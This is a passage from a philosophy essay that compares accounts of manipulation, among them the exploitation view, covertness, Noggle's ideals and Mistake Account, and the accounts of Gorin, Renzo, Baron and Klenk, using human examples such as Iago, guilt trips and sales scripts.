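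A defender of the exploitation view could instead deny that these friends manipulate you. This is quite plausible, because the case does not fit the authors' explanation of what is bad about manipulation. In the shorter paper, they say that people who discover they have been manipulated realise that they did not understand their own motivations, and that even a well-meaning manipulator harms the target by making him "opaque to himself". But you know that you stayed sober because you read that alcohol is fattening and didn't want to put on weight. The only thing you don't know is why the articles appeared. Most people would probably find the plot a little sly, and some would be annoyed to discover it, but it is not a clear enough case of manipulation to refute the exploitation view.

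In another example from the same paper, a psychiatrist's advertisement goes only to people whom the advertiser suspects of being depressed, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. The advertisement may be as accurate as the calorie articles, and people who respond to it may be just as glad that they did, but the authors say that it would count as manipulative on their account. The vulnerability is easy to find here, and it is easier to agree that this is manipulation than with the calorie articles.

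### Manipulation in the open

Several philosophers have proposed cases in which the manipulator hides nothing. Barnhill imagines a father, Mike, who thinks New York City is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel that way. She cancels the trip. Noggle's example is Satan tempting Christ while Christ fasts in the wilderness.

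Moti Gorin describes two employees competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival sets out to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he makes no secret of his intentions. After a particularly stressful event she takes a drink, which leads to more drinking and missed days at work, and the rival gets the promotion.

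Susser and colleagues reply that none of this is manipulation, for the same reason that parading the martinis is not. If you know that someone is tempting you or making you feel guilty, you can take that into account. If you cannot resist, the other person has coerced you, and if you can resist but don't, you have acted for bad reasons. In the shorter paper they also suggest that people who tempt or guilt others are usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. That may be true of many guilt trips, but Gorin's rival is not trying to hide anything. Accepting the reply would also mean substantially changing how people use the word, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists guilt trips among the tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation.

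Neither coercion nor persuasion by bad reasons accurately describes what happens to the recovering alcoholic. Susser and colleagues agree with Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited the volume containing Wood's chapter, that coercion makes it rational for the victim to comply. Valerie does well to give Cody her money. The alcoholic, by contrast, has an acceptable alternative, which is not to drink. If she cannot resist, it is because of her addiction, not because her rival has taken away her other options.

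It is also inaccurate to say that bad reasons persuaded her. People who drink out of weakness of will, or akrasia, act against their own judgment of what is best, so she may well think her rival gave her no reason to drink. The authors also call persuasion the paradigm of respectful influence, and his campaign was plainly not respectful.

Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, adds cases in which people know all about an influence and succumb anyway. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children, and she knows what the marketers are doing and why. She does her best to ignore them but begins to have doubts. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke an emotional reaction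 in her, but she still becomes more resentful of the media and the Left.

Susser and colleagues hold that once we become conscious of an influence, it becomes an ordinary part of how we make up our minds. But in the shorter paper's discussion of remedies, they admit that merely telling people someone is manipulating them will not neutralise the effects. People would also have to understand who the manipulator is, what strategies he is using, and why. Zaire understands more or less all of this, but the advertisements still work on her.

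Another of Klenk's cases is less convincing. In an example he takes from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise to treat black American defectors well. The black soldiers know this is a trick, and the Japanese know that they know. The real aim is to make white soldiers distrust their black comrades. But this works only if the white soldiers do not realise that the black soldiers have seen through the trick, so it is not a clear example of open influence.

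Klenk also objects that the covertness requirement makes manipulation depend on how the target reacts and not on what the manipulator does. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and she sees what he is doing. If manipulation has to be hidden, he has not manipulated her. Klenk worries that the requirement would lead us to blame victims for failing to notice, and lead governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

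This argument is weaker than his examples. A liar whom nobody believes has lied without deceiving anyone, but that does not mean people who believe lies are to blame for them. Susser and colleagues can also criticise the salesman for what he tried to do, because they count such attempts as manipulative practices. They want to begin by holding the companies that control the technology to account, rather than rely on public education alone.

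Klenk accepts that covertness has the one real advantage of separating manipulation from coercion. When an influence is open, it looks like coercion if the target goes along unwillingly, and it is not obvious what is wrong with it if the target goes along willingly. Klenk's own definition of manipulation is influence by someone who does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the target, and he allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation.

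Exploitation offers another way to distinguish manipulation from coercion. Unlike a coercer, the rival in Gorin's example leaves his colleague free to refuse and relies on her addiction to make her choose badly.

There is a little evidence about how people outside philosophy see manipulation. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues asked 164 UK participants how they perceived 42 techniques for influencing people in conversation. The participants saw persuasive techniques as covert and not very harmful, and "manipulative-coercive" techniques as overt and harmful. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Susser and colleagues' account. But the category combines manipulation with coercion, so the coercive techniques may be much of the reason participants saw it as overt.

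Most of the open cases fit the exploitation view well. Satan approaches Christ when Christ is hungry, though this is only attempted manipulation because Christ resists. The rival uses his colleague's addiction, the marketers use the doubts that a thirtieth birthday may bring, and the radicals use Marianne's loyalty to her own side. Janice's case is less certain. Concern for frightened parents is not obviously a weakness, but her guilt may be out of proportion to a trip to New York.

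Anyone who finds these cases convincing can drop the covertness requirement and still hold that manipulators exploit vulnerabilities. Susser and colleagues do the reverse, making hiddenness the only strictly necessary condition. The case of Gorin's rival also helps the exploitation view. He exploits an obvious vulnerability without hiding anything, and he is a much clearer manipulator than the friends who share the calorie articles, who hide their purpose but exploit no obvious vulnerability.

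## Manipulation as causing mistakes or misdirecting reasoning

Some philosophers define manipulation by what it does to the target's thinking, and require neither covertness nor a vulnerability. If one of these definitions is right, exploiting a vulnerability is not part of what manipulation is, although it might still be the only way to manipulate people.

### Levers and ideals

Noggle opens his 1996 paper with eight cases of manipulation that seem to have little in common. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her life savings. In another, an adult sulks until his friend gives him what he wants. In a third, the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle suggests that in all such cases the manipulator tries to lead somebody astray.

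He compares the target to a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. People's beliefs should be true, and they should attend only to those relevant to their situation. Their desires should match their own views about what they have most reason to do. Their emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and draw attention to what matters most in it. To act manipulatively is to try to move somebody's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

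In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates both Othello's beliefs and his emotions. He wants Othello to think that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with Cassio. He drops hints until Othello sees evidence in things he would normally have ignored, such as a misplaced handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession. Noggle points out that Iago can do this without telling an outright lie. A red herring can be true, since it only has to be irrelevant. Iago then plays on Othello's jealousy and anger until Othello murders Desdemona. The jealousy is inappropriate because she has been faithful.

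Unlike the exploitation view, Noggle's definition doesn't require a manipulator to exploit a vulnerability. We naturally say that Iago exploits Othello's jealous nature. But if Othello had been a trusting husband, and Iago had needed much better fake evidence to convince him, Iago would still have been leading him astray, and so manipulating him by Noggle's definition.

Noggle thinks the direction of an influence matters more than its method. Suppose you describe starving children vividly so that a listener will feel sad enough to give the children's suffering the importance you think it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation, because you are moving the listener's emotions towards what you take to be the ideal. Similarly, a psychologist may use conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own views about what there is reason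 to do. This is therapy, even though Skinner's students used the same technique to manipulate him. Noggle's account has an advantage over any view that defines manipulation simply as influence through a susceptibility. Compassion is a susceptibility too, so such a view would count the first example as manipulation.

Noggle keeps only one of the exploitation view's four conditions, that the manipulator act deliberately, and he changes what must be deliberate. Iago must intend Othello to fall short of the ideals, but he need not intend to use a vulnerability to do this, and he need not benefit from it. Because Noggle defines attempted rather than successful manipulation, his definition can apply even when the target has no vulnerability to exploit.

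### Whose ideals?

People disagree about how angry or guilty someone ought to feel, so Noggle has to say which ideals count. He considers objective ideals and the target's own, but settles on what the manipulator believes to be ideal for the target. One of his reasons is that lying works the same way, since someone who tells you something he believes to be false is lying even if it happens to be true. His other reason is that there is little point in forbidding manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it, and people usually know what they themselves think is ideal.

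A drawback of Noggle's account is that it implies sincere people never manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears he considers justified is not acting manipulatively, though we can condemn him for his racism. He also accepts that a child who sulks because he honestly thinks he deserves more attention is not manipulative. The guilt trip is harder to handle. In Barnhill's draft, Janice's father objects to a trip to Brazil because of the cost, and Barnhill stipulates that he thinks the guilt he causes is excessive. Without this stipulation, he would not be a manipulator on Noggle's account. In the version about New York, he thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. Anyone who still finds his behaviour manipulative has a counterexample to the account.

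Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, constructs more extreme ones. A racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student so that she will feel what he regards as a healthy fear of his own group. Another character, Egon, sincerely believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever suits him at the moment. He deceives people and plays on their emotions, but as long as he does so for his own benefit, he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them. On Noggle's account, then, he never manipulates anyone. Werner objects that we expect egocentric people with little concern for others to be more manipulative, not less.

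The account also counts some actions as manipulation when they are not. If Egon, in a moment of kindness, treats somebody honestly against his better judgment, he moves that person away from what he thinks is her ideal state. It would be very odd to say that he is manipulating her, as the account implies.

The alternatives also have problems. If the standard were the target's own ideals, Werner notes, the account would miss manipulators who take advantage of people who are irrationally guilt-ridden or submissive. A woman who believes she deserves to feel guilty does not fall short of her own ideals when somebody makes her feel guiltier. This gap is serious because people with distorted standards seem to be among the easiest to manipulate.

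Jason Hanna defends objective ideals. On this view, however, one friend could manipulate another by encouraging an attitude that both sincerely believe, after serious reflection, to be right. Noggle later proposed using the manipulator's ideals to decide whether an individual is guilty of manipulation, and objective ideals to decide questions of policy, such as whether health professionals may use nudges. Werner replies that nothing would then connect the two uses of the word "manipulation".

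One of Barnhill's examples suggests that disagreement about the ideals may not be a defect in this kind of account. The critic Richard Brody called Lars von Trier's handling of his themes in the film *Antichrist* "cheaply manipulative". Barnhill finds von Trier's films very sad and disturbing but not manipulative. In her view, people who call a sad film manipulative think it makes viewers sadder than the events warrant, while people who disagree think the sadness is appropriate. She and her friends had a similar argument about whether Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches inspired unwarranted hope. An account based on ideals would lead us to expect judgments about manipulation to vary with judgments about which emotions are appropriate. It explains what people are disagreeing about in these cases, though it doesn't settle who is right.

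### Barnhill's amendment

Barnhill thinks Noggle is largely right but that his definition is too broad. If Janice's father secretly gave her ecstasy to make her more agreeable, he would move her away from several ideals, but Barnhill would not call this manipulation. She therefore requires the manipulator to influence beliefs, desires or emotions directly. She also excludes plain lying, and admits that readers may find this ad hoc.

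Barnhill's main amendment concerns self-interest. When Rove tells the fictional Bush that invading Iraq will help him get re-elected, he encourages Bush to care too much about himself and too little about everyone else. Barnhill stipulates that Rove recognises this as a failing. Rove is therefore manipulating Bush on Noggle's definition, yet he seems only to be giving Bush information and advice. Barnhill describes the case as the mirror image of the guilt trip, because Janice feels too much guilt and acts with too little regard for herself.

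Manipulation can serve a person's interests, so it would not help to define it as making people act against them. A nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though the medicine is good for him. She therefore considers the kind of lapse as well as its outcome. On her account, manipulators make people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the circumstances. Responding to flirtation turns out well for this patient, but it is generally a poor way to make medical decisions.

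The reference to circumstances covers a variant of the case in which Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent. Before a debate, he reminds Bush that the opponent went to Princeton, knowing that Bush, a Yale graduate, will become visibly malicious and lose votes. Barnhill thinks cold, controlled competitiveness normally serves Bush well, but here it will hurt him.

The amendment concerns the target's interests, not the manipulator's ends, so it doesn't restore the fourth condition of the exploitation view. The nurse may want nothing for herself. The amendment does bring Noggle's account closer to the exploitation view in another respect, because Barnhill defines a weakness as a disposition to fall short of ideals in just these ways.

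It also has a drawback. Suppose a manager stirs up an employee's ambition until she betrays a friend for a promotion, and the promotion is as good for her as he said it would be. Many people would say that he has manipulated her, but on Barnhill's definition he probably has not, since ambition of this kind typically serves people's interests.

### Giving in as a mistake

Noggle's 1996 definition works best for trickery, though he also applied it to some kinds of pressure. In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. Noggle says that Hansel is playing on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more importance than it deserves. But Gretel might not overvalue his preference. She might think that it is her turn and that Hansel is being childish, and give in anyway. Her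 beliefs and emotions would then be sound, and only her choice would be at fault.

The Mistake Account, which Noggle defends in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, explains manipulative pressure by treating the choice itself as the mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry Noggle also wrote, such pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically, as Gretel does when she acts against her own judgment of what is best. An akratic choice is a mistake, like a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Noggle can therefore treat both trickery and pressure as ways of getting people to make mistakes, whereas Rudinow joined them with "or".

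The Mistake Account also settles part of the dispute about standards. Werner observes that calling something a mistake doesn't specify from whose point of view it is one. But in cases of pressure, the standard must be the target's, because acting akratically means acting against one's own judgment.

Noggle's account comes close to the exploitation view here, because Hansel's sulking can work in this way only if Gretel is liable to act against her judgment. So in cases of pressure, he in effect requires the influence to work through a weakness, even if only a momentary one. In cases of trickery, he requires only that the target can be wrong, and whether that is a vulnerability is a separate question. The manipulator must still be trying to cause the mistake, but need not profit from it.

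Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia. One difficulty is that people often have good reason to give in. Irving might tell Tonya that he will end their friendship if she carries out her plan. If she values the friendship more, she judges it best to give up the plan, so she makes no mistake in doing so. Yet Irving's threat is emotional blackmail, a standard example of manipulation. Likewise, a parent nagged for three weeks to buy a phone may decide that peace and quiet are worth the price.

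Noggle could classify this as situational manipulation, like Smith's treatment of the admitting officer. But that reply is awkward for him because he argues in his own encyclopedia entry that emotional blackmail tampers with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as Iago tampers with Othello's when he drops the handkerchief where it will mislead him. Noggle could also insist that people who give in to emotional blackmail usually know they shouldn't. That may be true, but it would only show that akrasia is typical of manipulative pressure, not necessary to it.

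Cohen also doubts that the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation is wrong. People often experience manipulation as a violation, whereas an ordinary mistake is just unfortunate. One could reply that the manipulator caused the mistake on purpose, but then the wrong seems to lie as much in what he did to the target as in her mistake. The exploitation view can readily describe what he did as using her.

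### Manipulating people who reason well

Moti Gorin argues that people can be manipulated without making any mistake in their reasoning. His article "Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?" (2014) challenges the common idea that manipulators bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. These are, roughly, the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's values, and act on the result. Gorin considers the versions of this idea one at a time in an earlier conference draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*.

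Manipulators sometimes work through their target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. For example, a medical researcher recruiting terminally ill patients might tell them truthfully that a new drug has serious side effects but extends life for twice as long as the standard drug, and leave out that this means two months instead of one. His plan depends on the patients' reasoning about what he has told them.

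Manipulators do not always interfere with their target's reasoning. Politicians who frighten the public before introducing a security bill do, because frightened people find it harder to assess the bill. But a doctor who quotes the survival rate instead of the fatality rate leaves her patient's reasoning alone and relies on a flaw already in it, the framing effect. This flaw need not lead the patient to the wrong decision. If he is panicking, the doctor may use it to get him to make the choice he would have made with a clear head.

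These cases still involve something that looks like a vulnerability, since the patients are desperate and people in general are prone to framing effects. Gorin's next case is different. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long philosophical reflection, that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin judges that James has manipulated Jacques, although James neither disturbed Jacques's reasoning nor relied on any bias in it.

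One could object that Jacques was wrong to think life without God is worthless, so his suicide was unreasonable even if it followed from his beliefs. Gorin therefore adds a case in which the target's conclusions are reasonable too. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, making true claims that you can easily check, and criticising other people for lying. Gorin says that if you found his diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

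The argument from this case can be put as follows:

1. If manipulators always bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities, nobody can manipulate you by engaging those capacities properly and leading you to beliefs that good reasons support.
2. The adviser engages your rational capacities properly, and the beliefs you form during the two months are ones you would hold if you were fully informed and rational.
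3. The adviser manipulates you during those two months.
4. Therefore, manipulators do not always bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities.

The case is also a problem for the exploitation view, because it is hard to say what weakness someone exploits by giving you a sound argument.

The second premise is true of the beliefs you form about the subjects of the adviser's arguments, but less clearly true of those you form about him. You begin to trust him, which you wouldn't do if you were fully informed, because you would know about the lie he is planning. Noggle can therefore say that the adviser does lead you astray, by giving you a false picture of his character.

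The third premise is also open to doubt. If the adviser dies before he can tell the lie, you have had two months of excellent advice, and it would be natural to say that he was preparing to manipulate you but never got the chance.

Belohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, defends Noggle against Gorin and argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. This account fits the adviser, and James if he keeps quiet about the inheritance, but not a teenager who openly nags for a phone.

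Jacques's case is harder for Noggle to explain. Jacques assesses the arguments carefully, and his desire to die matches what he believes he has reason to do. Gorin himself says that James exploited Jacques's belief that God's non-existence would be a reason for suicide. If a belief reached through long reflection can be a vulnerability, the exploitation view explains this case better than Noggle's 1996 account.

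### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin's own proposal starts from a contrast with rational persuasion. If you are trying to persuade someone and realise that your argument is unsound, you will normally stop, even if the other person hasn't noticed, because you want them to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator has no such motive to stop, because he cares only about the argument's effect. Gorin later describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", a formula the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes.

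An influence can fail to track reasons in several ways. The manipulator may think the target has no good reason to do what the manipulator wants, as in most harmful manipulation. Or he may think there are good reasons but not be moved by them, like the adviser, who wants you to trust him and doesn't care whether you should. A paternalistic manipulator does care, like a doctor who frames the figures to encourage an operation because she believes it is in her patient's interest. But she chooses that framing only because it will persuade the patient, and it has no bearing on whether the operation is a good idea.

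Like Noggle, Gorin requires the manipulator to act deliberately but does not require the target to have a vulnerability. His paternalistic cases also show that the manipulator need not seek a benefit for himself. For Gorin, whether influence is manipulative depends on how the manipulator's motives and methods relate to the target's reasons, so two people with equally good judgment and no relevant weaknesses could manipulate each other.

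Because so much depends on motives, the account may count too much as manipulation. A shopkeeper might give honest advice only because honest shops keep their customers. He would stop if honesty became unprofitable, so his advice tracks his profits and not his customers' reasons, yet few customers would complain of manipulation. Gorin could answer that failing to track reasons is only a necessary condition, since he describes it as "at least" that. But then something else must distinguish the shopkeeper from the adviser. The obvious difference is that the adviser means to take advantage of the trust he is building, and that explanation is much closer to the exploitation view.

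The encyclopedia also objects that there are many notions of a reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones. The account is hard to assess until we know which of them manipulators fail to track. Gorin's draft partly answers this by classifying cases by what the manipulator believes about the target's reasons. Gorin also considers how the manipulator chose his methods, and so handles Egon better than Noggle does. Egon believes that everyone has reason to do whatever suits him, so a test based only on his beliefs might again fail to count him as a manipulator. On Gorin's account, he manipulates people even when he sincerely thinks they ought to do what he wants, because he uses whatever methods work.

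### Turning a capacity against its owner

Massimo Renzo's "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (2025) treats exploitation, but not vulnerability, as central to manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action. As a result, people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulators do this by "exploiting our capacity to exercise our practical agency", or our ability to act on reasons, which they leave intact because they need it.

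Iago, for example, supplies the hints and the handkerchief, but he relies on Othello to work out what they seem to mean and to act on his conclusion. The plot would fail against a man who never drew inferences from what he saw. Iago does exploit something in Othello, but it is an ability Othello also needs to make good decisions. In Renzo's terms, the manipulator takes over the target's agency and turns it against itself.

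A manipulator can exploit a competence, so showing that he exploits something does not show that he exploits a weakness. A fraudster might give an auditor a perfectly consistent set of forged accounts. She checks every figure, and the more thorough she is, the more confident she becomes in the conclusion he wants her to reach. He exploits her thoroughness, but it would be strange to call that a weakness.

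Wood's idea that one can exploit a person's capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Iago might use Othello's reasoning by taking advantage of his jealousy. Renzo would then be describing what the manipulator uses, and the exploitation view would explain what enables him to use it. But Renzo's definition does not require a vulnerability, and the only candidate for one in the auditor's case seems to be that she can be wrong.

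The second half of Renzo's definition, about acting for the wrong reason, covers the case of Barnhill's nurse. The patient has excellent reason to take his medicine, but he takes it because she flirted with him. Renzo and Gorin also seem to disagree about the adviser because of this half of the definition. When you accept a sound argument because it is sound, you are responding to reasons as you should, so on Renzo's definition the adviser has apparently not manipulated you yet.

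The question of which reasons count arises for Renzo too. Othello thinks he has a reason to kill Desdemona, and if his reasons depend only on what he believes, he responds to them well. Renzo can therefore count Iago as a manipulator only if Othello's reasons depend at least partly on the facts. This need not make everyone who gives bad information a manipulator, because Renzo requires the interference to be intentional, and a friend who passes on a false rumour in good faith does not intend to mislead. Choosing between moral and prudential reasons is harder. Rove's advice helps Bush do what is good for his career but leads him away from what is morally right, so whether Rove interferes with Bush's response to his reasons depends on which kind of reason counts.

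The exploitation view describes Gorin's story about the recovering alcoholic more naturally than Renzo's account does, while Renzo's account is more natural for the auditor. The rival in Gorin's story does not seem to be using the alcoholic's ability to act on reasons. That ability stands in his way, and he succeeds when her addiction overcomes it.

Of the accounts that don't require a vulnerability, Renzo's is the closest to the exploitation view. The manipulator must act deliberately and make the target's agency serve his own ends, which Renzo thinks he does even when he means well. The influence must also work through something in the target, but Renzo drops the requirement that this be a vulnerability, which is the only difference between the two views.

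## Whether manipulation must be deliberate and self-serving

Renzo holds that manipulators act deliberately and serve their own ends, two conditions of the exploitation view that other philosophers have given up. Both conditions fit Iago, who plots Othello's ruin because he wants it. The first fits less well when a grandmother sulks without quite knowing why, and the second when a friend plays on a man's pride to get him to see a doctor.

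An influence can be more or less deliberate. A person may intend to affect somebody, choose a particular method, and know that the method works through a weakness. The exploitation view seems to require all three, since it is hard to deliberately exploit a vulnerability without any idea that it is there.

### Aim and recklessness

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On her view, the manipulator aims to get someone else to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it.

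Suppose a man wants his sister to host the family at Christmas, and whenever they talk he mentions how lonely their mother looked last year. He has never asked himself whether this is a fair way to settle the matter, and he hasn't noticed that his sister is unusually prone to guilt. On Baron's view he can still be manipulating her, but on the exploitation view he apparently isn't, because he doesn't deliberately use her proneness to guilt.

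Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their aim, which makes "recklessness" a rather loose term. In criminal law, a reckless person typically sees a risk and takes it anyway, but someone who is unaware of her aim can hardly weigh the risks of pursuing it. Baron presumably means something closer to not caring how one gets one's way.

In an earlier paper (2003), Baron treated manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how far, how, when, and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite extreme is influencing others too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. This view helps explain why manipulation need not be deliberate, since people can have a vice without planning to exercise it. But it doesn't define manipulation because, as Noggle points out in the encyclopedia, coercion is also an excess of influence. So is pressing sound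 arguments on someone who has every right to decide alone and has asked you to stop, but that isn't manipulative.

### Joan's gifts

Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives she feels are neglecting her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne later goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

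Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can reply that Joan is not manipulating her relatives. They may feel just as they would if she were, but a gift can make people uncomfortable without being a tactic. This reply is consistent, but the same reasoning applies to young children, who seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. The encyclopedia also quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as part of the disorder itself. It would be strange to conclude that these children and patients cannot manipulate anyone, even if their age or condition makes them less blameworthy.

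A defender of the exploitation view could concede less by replying that Joan does intend to make her relatives feel guilty but doesn't admit it to herself. Her pattern of giving could provide evidence for this. If her gifts grow whenever a nephew stops calling and shrink again once he visits, she seems to be pursuing an aim. The defender can then say that she uses her relatives' guilt purposefully, though not consciously.

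However, it would not be natural to call this "deliberate" when someone sincerely resolves to make nobody feel guilty and then picks the very present that will. If Joan manipulates her relatives, the exploitation view has to require purposeful rather than deliberate use of a vulnerability. That is a fairly small concession, because her gifts still work through her relatives' guilt. It is less clear whether that guilt is a vulnerability, since perhaps they really should call more often.

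### Disregarding reasons

Klenk rejects the deliberateness condition more thoroughly. He thinks philosophers have looked too much at what manipulators intend and too little at what they fail to care about. In the paper that he wrote against the covertness requirement, Klenk defines manipulative action by two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method.
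- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On this account, a typical manipulator wants you to do something and chooses a method he would have chosen even if it had not shown you your reasons for acting. He need not consciously think that he would have chosen it anyway.

Klenk's second condition concerns the method rather than the outcome. A car salesman may believe that a customer has good reason to buy the car and still manipulate her, if he doesn't care whether his pitch helps her see that reason. Similarly, parents often know why a small child should put on a coat but use whatever gets the coat on, and Klenk accepts that they are manipulating the child. He says the same of paternalistic officials who choose a nudge because it works better than an explanation.

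In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. The method need not be an argument, since a picture or a display of emotion may also help someone appreciate a reason. This account avoids a difficulty for Sunstein's definition of manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. People often have good reason to feel or do something without reflecting on it, and Klenk thinks helping them do so need not be manipulative.

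Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator need not want to damage anyone's reasoning. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants pupils to eat it. If they choose it for no good reason, that is a side effect.

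This example is a better objection to Noggle's 1996 account than to the exploitation view. On Noggle's account, a manipulator must try to make the target fall short of an ideal, and the manager is not trying to do that. The exploitation view requires only that he deliberately use a vulnerability as a means. He may well do so, because he knows that position affects what pupils choose. A clearer counterexample would need a manipulator who doesn't know this.

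### Manipulating without looking for a weakness

Dana answers the phone for a magazine and tries to stop subscribers from cancelling. She experiments with different sentences and keeps the ones that work. Soon she is telling every caller that the editors will be very sorry to lose them. She doesn't know why this works and has never wondered, but it works on callers who find it hard to disappoint people.

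On Klenk's account, Dana manipulates these callers. She wants them to stay, and she would use the sentence whether or not it showed them a reason to keep reading the magazine. But she has not looked for a weakness in them and doesn't know she has found one. She doesn't tailor her method to particular callers either, since everyone hears the same sentence.

A defender of the exploitation view could say that Dana deliberately exploits whatever makes the sentence work, like the assistant whose flattery succeeds because his manager is lonely, not because she is vain. But the assistant believed he was playing on a weakness. Dana has no such belief, and for all she knows, callers stay because the sentence reminds them how much they like the editors. She takes advantage of their reluctance to disappoint people only in the way that a driver following the fastest route takes advantage of a bridge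 he has never noticed. If she manipulates them, manipulation does not require deliberately exploiting a vulnerability, though the influence may still have to work through one.

Klenk's account also allows manipulation in which no weakness has any effect. Suppose the sentence that worked best had been a true statement about a large discount. Dana would have kept it for the same reason. The callers who stayed would have done so for a good reason, yet by Klenk's test she would still have manipulated them. The account seems to go too far here, because hardly anyone would complain of being manipulated by an accurate description of a discount.

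Klenk's own example of this kind is more persuasive. A politician discovers that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election, although she doesn't care about the environment herself. The voters respond sensibly to the arguments, but perhaps she looks manipulative because they assume she means what she says. If she told them at every rally that she used the arguments only because they won votes, they might think her cynical, but it would be much less natural to say she was manipulating them.

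### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk has stated his account in several importantly different ways. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that you avoid manipulating people only if you would have chosen another method had yours not revealed reasons to them. He notices a problem with using this test alone. If you could communicate with Mr Spock, the supremely logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs, you could never fail the test, because a proof always reveals reasons to Spock. Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him.

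He therefore adds that the method you choose must actually reveal reasons to the target. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because your proofs meet that requirement too. It also creates a new problem, because a teacher whose explanation is too muddled to reveal anything to her pupils would count as manipulating them, however hard she was trying to help them understand.

A later version, in Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), works better. It defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal and whose means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. On this definition, you can be manipulating Spock if you send him proofs only because nothing else works on him. The teacher is not manipulating her pupils, because she chose her explanation to show them something.

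Klenk also replaced the word "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. A fraudster may choose every word of a distressing message with great care and still be indifferent in Klenk's sense, because he chooses the words to get the money. Klenk adds that such a fraudster doesn't deceive for its own sake.

The 2024 version also loosens the first condition. Nobody has to intend the influence, as long as it has a function. Klenk's example is a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel. The design has the function of keeping customers locked in, even if no designer set out to trap them. This goes well beyond Baron and Manne, who were describing people with obscure motives. It also makes it easier to argue that software can manipulate.

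The most common objection to the account is that it counts too much as manipulation. Sellers seldom choose their methods to show buyers reasons to buy, so a great deal of ordinary commerce would be manipulative. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always bad. It can be proper for parents to manipulate small children and for lovers to manipulate each other.

That reply removes the moral objection, but it doesn't show that the account correctly identifies manipulation. If a ball is flying towards somebody's head, a bystander may shout "Duck!" because that's the quickest way to make her move. He doesn't care whether the shout reveals a reason or merely startles her. It would be odd to call this manipulation, even innocent manipulation. Klenk's treatment of advertising raises a similar doubt. He says that someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine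 can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about their goals. But if she chose an accurate poster only because it sells the most medicine, she seems as indifferent as the politician.

### Looking into the influencer's heart

One objection to defining manipulation by the influencer's state of mind is that other people can't easily see that state of mind. Werner raises this objection to Noggle's 1996 account, in which manipulators lead people away from what the manipulators themselves consider ideal. Noggle conceded that it would often be hard to tell whether someone else was acting manipulatively, and suggested that people examine their own intentions instead.

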